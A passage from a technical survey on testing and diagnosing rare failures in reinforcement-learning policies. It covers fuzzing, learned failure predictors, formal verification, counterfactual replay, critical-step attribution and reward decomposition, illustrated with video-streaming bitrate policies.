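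Errors in the predictor also distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose the predictor in the example wrongly treats a dangerous condition as ordinary. Most test campaigns would miss the fault and report a rate that is too low. Occasionally, a campaign would find it. In a campaign of 10,000 runs, a single failure with a weight of 1.49 would add about 15 in 100,000 to the estimate, nearly six times the true rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, and using those results if they include several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone, but it doesn't protect against a fault too rare for random testing to find.

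Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, provide data on how well the assumption holds. They took the training logs of three agents, which parked a car, kept a humanoid upright and drove around a track, and reran thousands of the logged conditions with the finished agents. Only 2 to 10 percent of the outcomes changed. That sounds reassuring, but most episodes succeed both times, and the failures alone look quite different:

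| Task | Logged failures that the finished agent passes | Finished agent's failures that the log records as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 60% | about 30% |
| Humanoid | about 59% | about 57% |
| Track driving | about 38% | about 44% |

These shares follow from the published counts and failure rates. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since each condition was run only once. Even so, much of a training log will be inaccurate as a list of the finished agent's faults.

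The log was still useful for ranking. On the parking task, Xu and colleagues scored each predictor by its average precision down the ranked list. Random ordering would score 0.014. A network given only starting conditions and outcomes, much like Uesato's predictor, scored 0.061, and DreamTest scored 0.120. However, these agents failed in 1.4 to 12.8 percent of episodes, so the experiment does not show how well the approach works for a fault that occurs in one session in 100,000.

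DreamTest uses more of the log than earlier predictors did. It trains a world model, including a copy of the agent's behaviour, on the logged steps and uses it to imagine episodes from a new starting condition. It scores the condition by the predicted chance of failure at the end of each imagined episode, averaged over several episodes. The Atari experiments showed that a world model can be poor even when the agent plays well, but this one only has to rank dangerous conditions near the top of a list for the real simulator to check. In 50 simulator runs, the best DreamTest searches found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 on the track. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. Random testing found at most four on any task.

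Whether a failure is new matters because many searches start from logged failures and change them slightly. One DreamTest search on the track averaged 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33.0 were exact repeats of logged failures.

### Fuzzing and its rivals

*Fuzzing* is a software-security technique in which a program makes small random changes to test inputs, runs them, and keeps the promising ones to change again. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, 2021) adapted it to agents that make a series of decisions. It keeps a changed starting condition if it lowers the agent's total reward or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found more than 80 sequences that ended in a crash for each of five models.

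Several successors followed, and each performed well in the paper that introduced it. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks. An updated MDPFuzz came first on all three. Random testing beat the other four fuzzers on two of them, driving a car up a hill and walking on two legs. It did well because it spends no time guiding the search, so it can run more tests. On the hill task it completed about 627,000 tests, compared with 86,000 for CureFuzz, which trains a network to judge how novel each test is. Guidance helped on the third task, which used CARLA, a detailed city-driving simulator in which each method completed only about 2,000 tests. MDPFuzz found 291 crashes there on average and random testing found 157, although the MDPFuzz count varied widely between runs.

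The agents in that study failed in 1.1 to 7.2 percent of random tests. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied more reliable agents and counted the runs needed to find a first failure. Their method places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier tests and favours conditions an engineer believes are difficult.

| Task | Failures per 100,000 random runs | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Lin and colleagues' method |
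|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Driving up a hill | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid walking | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

The MDPFuzz figures exclude 2,000 preparatory runs. The reward explains much of the pattern. In the pole task, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so the reward can't show which successes came closer to failure. In the landing task, some harmless conditions produce low rewards, which draw the search away from the real failures. In the hill task, low-reward conditions surround the failures and lead MDPFuzz towards them.

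In streaming, Pensieve's reward is lowest on the worst connections, so a fuzzer that searches for low rewards would mostly find sessions that no policy could have saved. Kang and colleagues handled a similar problem by counting a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same starting condition. A streaming engineer could run RobustMPC on the same network trace and keep only the traces on which Pensieve fails and RobustMPC does not. This would wrongly discard faults that the two policies share.

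Many failures can also come from a few faults. Kang and colleagues grouped crashes by how they unfolded. The 291 crashes that MDPFuzz found in CARLA fell into two groups, while the 188 found by a slower fuzzer based on an image-generation technique fell into about ten. Different fuzzers found starting conditions that barely overlapped, so a team with the resources should run more than one.

Random testing plus an engineer's guesses about difficult conditions is a sensible start for a policy like Pensieve, whose simulator runs thousands of sessions an hour. Learned predictors make more sense when each run takes minutes or needs a person to watch it. Guesses find only the kinds of failure that somebody suspected, so Lin and colleagues also spread their tests evenly.

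### Searching without a definition of failure

These methods all need a test for whether an episode failed. Without one, an engineer can look for unusual behaviour instead. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) describes REACT, which evolves a set of starting states by repeatedly changing and recombining them. It favours states that lead to episodes unlike those already in the set, judged by the path taken, the variety of places visited and the average probability that the policy gave to its own actions. A person then has to watch the episodes and decide whether anything is wrong. A failure would not stand out if the policy followed a familiar path and gave its actions high probability.

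A search can set up some states that could never occur in real use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by letting a separate exploration policy take over partway through an episode, steer the agent somewhere unfamiliar and hand control back. Every state reached this way is possible, at least in the training environment. Videos of what the agent did next helped people more than videos of ordinary episodes on one of two tests, but the experiment used a small maze and a hand-written exploration policy.

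### Rules that describe the failing episodes

A list of 2,000 failed episodes is hard to use unless someone can say what the episodes have in common. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduced STARLA, which searches for failures and then produces rules that describe them.

STARLA first simplifies the states using the agent's Q-values. It divides each action's Q-value by a chosen number d, rounds up, and treats two states as the same *abstract state* if the results match for every action. With d = 1, a streaming state with Q-values of 3.2 and 1.7 would match one with 3.9 and 1.1, because both pairs round up to 4 and 2. In the pole-balancing task, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035. A classifier then learned to predict failure from the abstract states in each episode, with 97 percent accuracy. Setting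 d too small left too many abstract states to learn from, and setting it too large removed information the classifier needed.

A genetic algorithm uses that prediction to guide its search, changing episodes and joining parts of different ones where their abstract states match. With equal budgets, STARLA found 2,367 failures in the pole task and 466 in a modified hill task, while random testing found 1,789 and 390. These agents were unreliable, and about a third of the random pole-balancing episodes failed, so the comparison provides little evidence about finding rare faults.

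Finally, a decision tree learns to separate failed from successful episodes, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. One rule for the pole task describes episodes that include S12 and S23 but not S5. To interpret it, the researchers looked at typical cart positions and pole angles in each abstract state. In S12 and S23, the cart is near the right-hand edge of the track and the pole leans steeply to the right. The agent has to push right to save the pole, which sends the cart over the edge. S5 is an earlier position with enough room to recover, so the rule describes episodes in which the agent reached the edge without passing through that position. An engineer can then check, for example, what the agent does when it first drifts to the right.

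The rules for the pole task had a median precision of 98.75 percent and a recall of 98.9 percent on data in which half the episodes were failures. A rule with those rates would wrongly flag about 1.3 percent of successful episodes. If only one session in 100,000 failed, about 1,270 sessions would match the rule for every real failure. The rule could still help an engineer understand failures already found, but it would be useless as an alarm on live traffic. In addition, the failed episodes came from the search and the successful ones from random runs, so the tree may have partly learned to tell those two sources apart.

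### Proving that a small network cannot fail

Testing covers only some possible inputs. *Formal verification* treats the network as a set of equations and checks whether any input in a given range breaks a stated rule. The result is either an input that breaks the rule or a proof that none exists in that range.

A toy streaming policy makes the idea concrete. It has two inputs, the network speed v, between 0 and 6 Mbps, and the seconds of video in the buffer, b. It prefers Pensieve's top bitrate to the lowest one whenever this score is above zero:

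score = max(0, v − 2) − 1.5 × max(0, 4 − b)

The rule to check is that the policy never picks the top bitrate with 2 seconds or less in the buffer. In that range 4 − b is at least 2, so the second term is always active and only the first has two cases. If v is 2 or less, the score is at most −3 and the rule holds. If v is above 2, the score is v − 2 − 1.5 × (4 − b), which reaches its maximum of 1 at v = 6 and b = 2, so the rule fails there. At 6 Mbps, a four-second chunk at 4.3 Mbps takes 2.9 seconds to arrive, so the video would freeze for 0.9 seconds. Random testing would find this only if a simulated viewer happened to have both a fast connection and a nearly empty buffer.

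Each unit of this type doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with 48 such units, as many as Aurora has in its hidden layers, could have 2⁴⁸ cases, or about 280 trillion. Solvers rule out most cases without checking them individually, but the method still suits small networks best. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built whiRL, a platform that checks neural policies for congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling in this way. They proved that the policies met some natural requirements and found specific situations where the policies violated others.

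Verification can find a fault however rare it is, but it does not show how often customers would encounter it. The input that triggers the fault may never occur. For example, a solver that treats Pensieve's 25 inputs as independent could return a history of download speeds and download times that contradict each other. Someone also has to write the rule to check, and "the picture never freezes" would fail for every policy because connections sometimes drop. Checking a whole session requires linking one copy of the neural network for each decision, 48 for Pensieve's test video, with a model of the Internet connection between them.

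The methods differ a good deal in what an engineer has to supply:

| Method | Simulator | Test for failure | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Yes | Yes | Ability to run it |
| Uesato's predictor | Yes | Yes | Ability to run it, plus outcomes of training episodes |
| DreamTest | Yes, to confirm failures | Yes | Ability to run it, plus step-by-step training logs |
| MDPFuzz | Yes | Yes | Ability to run it, plus states and rewards |
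| Lin's method | Yes | Yes | Ability to run it, plus a guess about what is difficult |
| STARLA | Yes | Yes | Q-values and some training episodes |
| REACT | Yes | No | Action probabilities |
| Verification | No, for single decisions | A written rule | All the weights |

Outside auditors can rarely get the weights or the training logs. If the company provides a simulator, their remaining options are random testing, MDPFuzz and Lin's method.

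### Services that have only logs

Many services have no trustworthy simulator, because nobody can simulate very accurately how a shopper will react to a price or how a user will react to a month of notifications. But these services have records of real sessions, often millions a day, that include rare failures. Engineers can look for these failures in customer complaints, sessions with extreme measurements, and groups of customers who do worse than others.

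Complaints can reveal harms that the company never thought to measure. They are also evidence that a customer was bothered, which a low reward is not. But few people complain. In the earlier example, a fault affects 100 people a day on a service with 10 million sessions. If one in 50 of those people contacts support, the company receives two complaints a day, probably in different words and handled by different staff. Customers also cannot complain about harms they do not notice, such as being offered a higher price than other people or never getting an important notification. Engineers can use a complaint only if they can match it to a session and to the state that the policy received, which requires logs like Horizon's.

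Engineers can find extreme sessions without waiting for anyone to report a problem, for example by listing every session with a freeze of more than 30 seconds. But most of these freezes may have nothing to do with the policy. If one session in 1,000 has such a freeze, the list grows by 10,000 sessions a day, and the 100 caused by the fault make up 1 percent of it. Replaying each session's recorded network speeds with a second policy would remove many of the cases where no policy could have prevented the freeze, though the recording shows only the speeds that the connection reached with the original choices. The list also leaves out harms that aren't measured. A recommender that steers someone towards upsetting videos may produce a long session with a high reward, which looks like a success.

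Comparing groups of customers works well when a fault is concentrated in one group. Suppose all 100 failures occur on one model of television that accounts for 0.1 percent of sessions. The failure rate on that model is 1 percent, a thousand times the overall rate, and anyone who breaks the figures down by device will see it. If the same 100 failures are spread evenly over all devices, regions and Internet providers, no such breakdown will show them.

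Finer breakdowns also produce false alarms. With 20 device types, 50 Internet providers and 24 hours of the day, 10 million sessions split into 24,000 groups of about 417. If long freezes occur in one session in 1,000 at random, about 22 of those groups will have at least four of them, which is nearly ten times the average rate. The engineer should check any suspicious group against another day's data before looking for a cause.

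Researchers working on image classifiers have automated this kind of search and call the weak groups *error slices*. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts. The method collects the classifier's mistakes, finds the concepts that most influence the predictions, and groups mistakes with the same pattern of concept errors, so each group comes with the concepts that define it. Earlier methods either found weak groups without explaining them or described them with a separate language model, which could be wrong about what the classifier had relied on.

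Applying this to a decision policy would take some changes. Unlike a classifier's label for an image, a single choice of bitrate has no correct answer to compare it with, so the engineer would have to label whole sessions as failed or not and group them by known facts such as device, region and connection type. The engineer would also have to look at how CB-SLICE ranks its groups, because the ranking could hide rare faults. It multiplies each group's score by 1 − exp(−N/τ), where N is the group's size and τ is a constant set by the user, to move small groups down the list because they are often noise. A rare fault is likely to form a small group, and with τ at 50, a group of five failures would keep less than 10 percent of its score.

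Complaints, extreme sessions and weak groups reveal only failures that have already happened. Logs from the current policy contain no sessions on a television model that goes on sale next month, and they may contain few of the states that a retrained policy would reach. If the service has even a rough simulator, an engineer can start from a logged failure and search for others by making small changes to the connection speed or the buffer to see how far the fault extends. The engineer would have to discard repeats of the original session when counting the results.

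## Which decision caused the failure, and what the policy expected

Most decisions in a failed session did no harm, so the engineer's next task is to find the *critical step*, the decision that would most alter the outcome if changed. If the service has a simulator, the most direct method is *counterfactual replay*, rerunning the session with one thing changed and the rest held fixed.

### Trying every alternative

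The three-chunk streaming session from the first section is short enough to check by hand. The connection delivered 2 Mbps, the policy chose 1.85, 4.30 and 1.85 Mbps, and the picture froze for 2.3 seconds during the second download. Each decision had five alternatives, so testing them all takes 15 reruns. The table shows the highest-scoring alternative at each chunk, with the other two bitrates unchanged and no discounting.

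| Chunk changed | Best alternative (Mbps) | Freeze | Session score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.3 s | −6.79 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.1 s | −0.63 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0 s | 5.55 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 2.3 s | −8.09 |

The second chunk is the critical step. A full Pensieve session of 48 chunks needs 240 reruns, which its simulator could finish in under 90 seconds. In practice, the engineer would usually let the policy choose the later bitrates again, because a different buffer level would have changed those choices.

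The table also shows that a failure can have more than one possible correction. If the service counts only freezes longer than a second as failures, lowering the first chunk to 0.75 Mbps would have prevented this one, although 1.85 Mbps was a sensible choice there. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success. It allows only corrections to the ideal action at each step, which would rule out lowering the first chunk's bitrate. But this definition works only if someone can supply the ideal actions, and a streaming service has no list of them.

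### Predicting the outcome from the episode

Trying every alternative becomes expensive when an episode has thousands of steps, and impossible when the action is a continuous quantity, such as Aurora's sending rate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, instead looked for important steps in recorded episodes. Their method needs the states, actions and final rewards, but not the policy's weights or Q-values. It has three parts:

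1. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, converts each step's state and action into a short list of numbers. A second small network summarises the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, reduces each step to a single number f. It measures similarity both between individual steps and between whole episodes.
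3. A linear formula predicts the final reward as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T, where T is the number of steps. The weight w_t is the importance of step t.

The weights are the same for every episode, so a large w₃₀ means the thirtieth step generally matters. That makes some sense in a game that always starts in much the same way, but in streaming the thirtieth chunk of one session has little in common with the thirtieth chunk of another. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the generally important ones, or use a small network to compute separate weights for each episode.

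They tested the explanations by replay. From the steps ranked highest, they took the longest unbroken run, replayed the episode up to that point, forced random actions during the run and then let the policy finish. If the run makes up a share p_l of the episode and the final reward changes by a share p_d of the largest possible change, the score is

log(p_l) − log(p_d)

Lower scores are better. A run of steps that covers 5 percent of the episode and shifts the reward by half its range scores −2.3, while one that covers half the episode and has the same effect scores 0. EDGE had the best scores on Pong and two simulated contests between robots. When the researchers forced random actions at 30 commonly important steps, the Pong agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 when other methods chose the steps. In the two robot contests, the best other method came within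 about 2 points of EDGE.

Lost games are more like the failures an investigator has to explain. Guo and colleagues replayed them with random actions at the important steps and saved any actions that led to a win. Adding these to the policy raised its win rate by only 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. In one lost Pong game, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the paddle missed the ball, and the researchers concluded that the agent was out of position. If so, the decision that put it there came before those steps. A model trained to predict outcomes is likely to give more weight to steps where the outcome is already obvious. In a streaming session, for example, a frozen picture strongly predicts a low score, but the harmful choice of bitrate came earlier.

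### Learning where random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, brought intervention into the training itself. They train a second network, the mask, which sees each state and decides whether the policy keeps its action or takes a random different one. If η is the average total reward, the mask tries to minimise

|η(policy with some random actions) − η(original policy)|

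The mask also receives a bonus for randomising more steps, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by never intervening. A state counts as important if the mask rarely randomises the action there. In Pong, the agent can move almost at random while the ball travels towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. The method requires a simulator and the ability to query the policy, but not access to the policy's weights.

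Across ten games and control tasks, the masked policy's reward differed from the original's by 5.17 percent on average and 14.98 percent at most. In new games, Cheng and colleagues then randomised the 10 percent of steps that each method ranked most important. The next table shows the change in win rate in percentage points. "Highest value" picks the states with the highest predicted return, and LazyMDP picks those where the best Q-value is furthest above the average.

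| Game | EDGE | Highest value | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (robot contest) | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask came first in every game, although in Connect 4 its lead over EDGE was smaller than the variation between runs. The results also depend on the set-up. In the robot contest, the agent lost 2.6 points in this comparison when attacked at the steps EDGE picked, but 35 in EDGE's own paper, which attacked a fixed 30 steps.

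StateMask's main weakness for rare failures is that it is trained to preserve an average. If random actions in some state are disastrous in only one session in 100,000, they hardly change η, so the mask can freely randomise actions in that state. An engineer could reduce the problem by training the mask only on sessions that start like the failed one. Cheng and colleagues also note that helpful and harmful steps can cancel out within an episode, so the method may miss both.

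Later methods differ mainly in the material they need. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) predicts the return from video alone and finds the frames that the prediction depends on. History eXplanation based on Predicates lets the engineer state the outcome as a yes-or-no condition, such as "the buffer is empty". According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it then ranks the actions in a sequence by how much they mattered to that condition. Such a condition suits rare failures better than a change in average reward does. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that methods built on collected episodes, such as EDGE, cannot assess states missing from those episodes. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) points out that StateMask and *RICE* (2024), which uses a similar mask to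 decide where to resume training, both need a reasonably competent policy, which a deployed service would normally have.

A critic offers a cheaper starting point. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes a way to retrain driving policies that restarts failed episodes from an earlier moment. It looks at the critic's predicted returns over a period before the failure, takes the highest one, V_max, and the one at the failure, V_f, and sets a threshold:

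V_thr = V_max − ρ × (V_max − V_f)

The restart point is the last saved state for which the critic predicted a return of at least V_thr. If V_max is 60, V_f is −20 and ρ is 0.5, V_thr is 20. An engineer who kept Pensieve's critic could use the same method. However, if the critic fails to predict the freeze, its predicted return stays high until the picture freezes, and the search starts too late.

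### A step can matter without being a mistake

EDGE's fidelity test and StateMask both measure what happens when random actions replace the policy's own. This finds steps where it was possible to do badly, including many where the policy did well. Take an invented streaming session that scored 40:

| | Chunk 12 | Chunk 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the policy's choice | 40 | 40 |
| Average score with another bitrate | 5 | 42 |
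| Score with the best other bitrate | 38 | 70 |

The policy made the best choice at chunk 12, but at chunk 20 it missed an option worth 30 more points. A test with random actions would still rank chunk 12 far above chunk 20, because a random bitrate at chunk 12 lowers the score by 35 points on average. The average for chunk 20 hides the better option because the other four alternatives score only 35. To find mistakes, an engineer has to try specific alternatives and look at the best one.

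Even the choice at chunk 20 may not have been a mistake given what the policy could observe. The viewer's train may have been about to enter a tunnel, which the state does not show. In most other sessions with the same state, the lower bitrate would only have made the picture worse. Replay with hindsight shows which choice would have been best in this session, but whether the policy should have made that choice depends on the average outcome over all sessions that produce the same state.

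### Keeping everything else the same

Pensieve draws each bitrate from a set of probabilities, so the engineer should reuse the same random numbers when replaying a session with one decision changed. Otherwise a later chunk may be sent at a different bitrate by chance, leading the engineer to credit the improvement to the wrong decision.

The recorded network speeds cause a less obvious problem, because they partly depend on the original choices. A connection needs time to reach full speed, so a small chunk can download at a lower speed than a large one on the same line. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in more than ten months of Puffer data covering over 56 million chunk downloads. Suppose a chunk at 4.30 Mbps downloaded at 2 Mbps, but one at 1.85 Mbps would have downloaded at only 1.6 Mbps. With 4 seconds of video in the buffer, an ordinary replay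 uses the recorded 2 Mbps, so the smaller chunk takes 3.7 seconds and the picture doesn't freeze. The real download would have taken 4.6 seconds and frozen the picture for 0.6 seconds.

CausalSim therefore treats the measured speed as a product of two causes:

measured speed = F(chosen bitrate, hidden network condition)

next state = G(current state, measured speed, chosen bitrate)

CausalSim estimates the hidden condition at each step, then holds it fixed to compute the speed that another bitrate would have reached. The estimate relies on an experiment in which Puffer assigned viewers to streaming algorithms at random. The hidden conditions should therefore have the same distribution for every algorithm, and CausalSim trains its networks so that its estimates do too. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) later treated the same streaming problem as a case where,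 for a given bitrate, each hidden condition leads to a different speed, so an analyst can infer the condition from the speed.

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim by using data on other algorithms to predict how often a given algorithm would stall. Its errors were at most 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for ordinary replay. They also used it to help choose new settings for BOLA1, which had been stalling too often on Puffer. In live use, the new settings cut the stall rate by a factor of 2.6, to 0.7 times that of a standard algorithm. Ordinary replay had predicted 1.34 times the standard algorithm's rate, so it would have led them to reject the new settings. These checks all concern groups of viewers. Nobody can observe how a particular failed session would have gone at another bitrate, so a replay of that session is still an estimate.

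Services whose outcomes fall into a few categories, such as whether a customer opens a message, need a different way to hold luck fixed. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) model each outcome by drawing a random number g for every possibility and picking the one with the largest log(probability) + g. Drawing g from the Gumbel distribution ensures that each outcome occurs with the right probability. After seeing what happened, the analyst draws values of g that are consistent with it and reuses them with the probabilities that a different action would have produced. They used this on simulated sepsis patients to find the episodes where a new policy would probably have changed the outcome most, so that experts could review those first. The Gumbel rule is an assumption, and other rules that give the same probabilities can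 lead to different counterfactuals.

Preventing some failures requires changing more than one decision, and a 48-chunk session has 28,200 possible ways to change two. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents an algorithm that avoids trying them all. It uses the Gumbel model to find the best sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions. The paper reports tests on synthetic data and records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

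Language-model agents add another difficulty because they may act differently when restarted from the same point. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) handles this with a placebo. It restores a simulated retail back office to its state before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. The placebo repeats this procedure with the original action. The score, *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates. The placebo is needed because agents restarted at random steps with their original action succeeded 27.7 percent of the time.

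Canale and Soulis gave 13 language models the records of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked each model to choose one step in each run and propose a replacement action. The best model's causal repair was 51.3 points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. In one run, an agent paid a customer's refunds but sent no acceptable email. Replacing the email at step 43 raised successes from one in five to five in five. Looking up an order at step 34 also helped, raising them from none to three. Changing a refund at step 42, just one step before the most successful change, lowered them from three to none, and a person reading the record might not have noticed that it would do harm. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that any claim that part of an agent's history caused its behaviour should be tested this way, by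 restoring the same state, changing only that part of the history, and letting the same agent continue.

### Faults outside the policy

Replays can also mislead if the system never carried out the policy's choice. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) propose treating such failures as a fault-diagnosis problem. They take the policy as given and look for actions that were executed incorrectly. In streaming, for example, the policy might choose 1.85 Mbps while a bug makes the player request the 4.30 Mbps file.

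The formal problem starts with a policy, a simulator and a series of observations. A consistency function scores from 0 to 1 how likely the observations would be if every action had worked normally. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, the task is to find the faulty actions. This is fairly easy when the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, because the first observed state that differs from the computed one exposes the fault. It is harder when outcomes are random, observations are missing or the fault comes and goes.

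To help others test diagnosis methods, Natan and colleagues released thousands of recorded runs on seven standard tasks, including Pong, a taxi game and pole balancing. At each step of a run, a *fault mode* has a set probability of changing the policy's chosen action to a different one. The paper also defines the diagnosis problem, but does not test a solution.

The proposal leaves out two other sources of failure that a service has to consider, wrong inputs and the environment. For streaming, an engineer could separate the four cases with these comparisons:

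| Possible fault | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | Recompute the state from the player's raw events and compare it with the state the policy received |
| Faulty execution | Compare the chosen bitrate with the file the player requested |
| Environment | Replay the session with every other bitrate and with another policy, and see whether all of them freeze |
| Policy | Check that the inputs and execution were correct and that a better choice was available |

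*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) gives an example of wrong inputs. A leg sensor on a walking robot gave readings that were off by a constant amount, and the robot drifted sideways. The researchers approximated the policy with a simpler model that adds up a contribution from each sensor. The faulty sensor accounted for 49 percent of the abnormal corrections. Replacing its readings with normal values for that point in the stride, without changing the policy, raised successful walks from 3 in 16 to 16 in 16. The fault was therefore in the sensor, which retraining the policy would not have repaired.

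Faults can also enter during training, between the simulator and the program that trains the policy. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted values passing between the two. Unless every value was wrong, checking whether the learning curve reached a set level caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing the curve with those of ten clean runs caught at most 21 percent. Recording every step on both sides and comparing the records caught every fault that crossed the boundary, and added a median of 3 percent to training time on one task. The simulator can also be wrong. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) uses equations that physical motion should obey. In all seven tests that altered a single constant, such as a mass or the strength of gravity, its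 method identified which constant was wrong. The paper also notes that a procedure that always names the most likely fault would report a fault in correct software every time. Any diagnosis method therefore needs to be able to report that it found no fault.

### Splitting the expected return into parts

Once the engineer has found a critical step and ruled out faults elsewhere, the next question is why the policy preferred its action. A single Q-value of 6.0 does not show whether the system predicted a sharp picture with some freezing or a modest picture with none. *Reward decomposition* splits the prediction into named parts. It works because the reward is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

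Q(s, a) = Q_quality(s, a) + Q_stalling(s, a) + Q_switching(s, a)

Juozapaitis and colleagues developed this approach in 2019 for policies that learn Q-values. For each action, the network outputs one value per part of the reward. The policy chooses the action with the highest total, so these values determine the decision. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to present them. A *reward difference explanation* subtracts one action's values from another's, part by part. When there are many parts, a *minimal sufficient explanation* lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

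Here is an invented decision between two bitrates, with the result that followed:

| | High bitrate, predicted | Medium bitrate, predicted | High bitrate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 9.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Stalling | −2.1 | −0.5 | −8.0 |
| Switching | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

The predicted differences are +2.2 for quality, −1.6 for stalling and −0.5 for switching, so quality alone is enough to explain why the policy chose the high bitrate. The actual return was 5.9 lower than predicted, all because of stalling. At Pensieve's weight of 4.3 per second, the predicted stalling penalty corresponds to about half a second of freezing and the actual penalty to nearly two seconds. The choice was also very close, and the policy would have chosen the medium bitrate if the predicted stalling penalty had been 2.3 instead of 2.1.

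The gap does not prove that the prediction was wrong, because a Q-value is an average over possible futures. If stalling incurs a penalty of 8.0 in 26 percent of such cases and none in the rest, the correct average is 2.1, and this viewer was unlucky. To check the prediction, the engineer needs other sessions with similar states where the policy also chose the high bitrate. If the prediction is right, the average penalty over 100 such sessions should normally fall within about 0.7 of 2.1. An average of 6 would show that the system underestimates stalling in these states.

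The table also doesn't show how the medium bitrate would have turned out. If the connection failed completely, the picture would have frozen at that bitrate too, and only a replay can check that. The extra stalling may also have come from a bad choice several chunks later, because the return includes everything up to the end of the session. And the parts don't show which input led to the low stalling estimate.

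### Estimating the parts for an existing policy

Pensieve and Aurora do not output separate Q-values for each part, and retraining a deployed policy to get them might make it worse. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, estimate the parts with a separate network and leave the policy alone. The procedure is as follows:

1. Replay recorded network traces in the simulator with the finished policy. In some runs, force a different first action and then let the policy continue, so that the data include choices it would not normally make.
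2. At each step, add up the later rewards for quality, stalling and switching separately, with the usual discounting.
3. Train a network to predict these totals from the state and the action. To get by with less data, it takes the state in the form that the policy's own network has already computed.
4. To explain a decision, ask the trained network about the chosen action and an alternative, and compare the parts.

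An alternative to CrystalBox is to simulate possible futures whenever someone asks for an explanation, using network speeds from old traces because future speeds are unknown. Patel and colleagues compared CrystalBox with two versions of this approach, one that chose traces at random and one that chose them from sessions that had looked similar so far. They tested the methods on *maguro*, the best streaming policy on Puffer at the time, and on Aurora, using traces kept out of training. CrystalBox had the lowest squared error for every part of the reward on both tasks, for actions the policy took and for alternatives. It also took under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250. The differences between the methods shrank when the researchers included all the streaming traces, most of which had plenty of speed to spare.

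In one example, two streaming states had very similar histories, but the policy chose a medium bitrate in the first and a high bitrate in the second. LIME, a popular method that lists the inputs with the most influence on a decision, gave much the same list for both. CrystalBox predicted a large stalling penalty for the high bitrate in the first state and none in the second, which explains the different choices.

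The predictions can also serve as warnings. Patel and colleagues raised an alert whenever the predicted value of any part of the reward crossed a threshold. The alerts caught most long stalls with few false alarms, while the simulations missed every long stall. They also used the predictions to investigate a policy that lowered the bitrate even when conditions looked good. When stalling had a weight of 100 in the reward, the stalling part was usually the main reason for the drop. With weights of 25 and 10, the policy lowered the bitrate less often, and stalling was less often the reason. This is some evidence that the reward was at fault.

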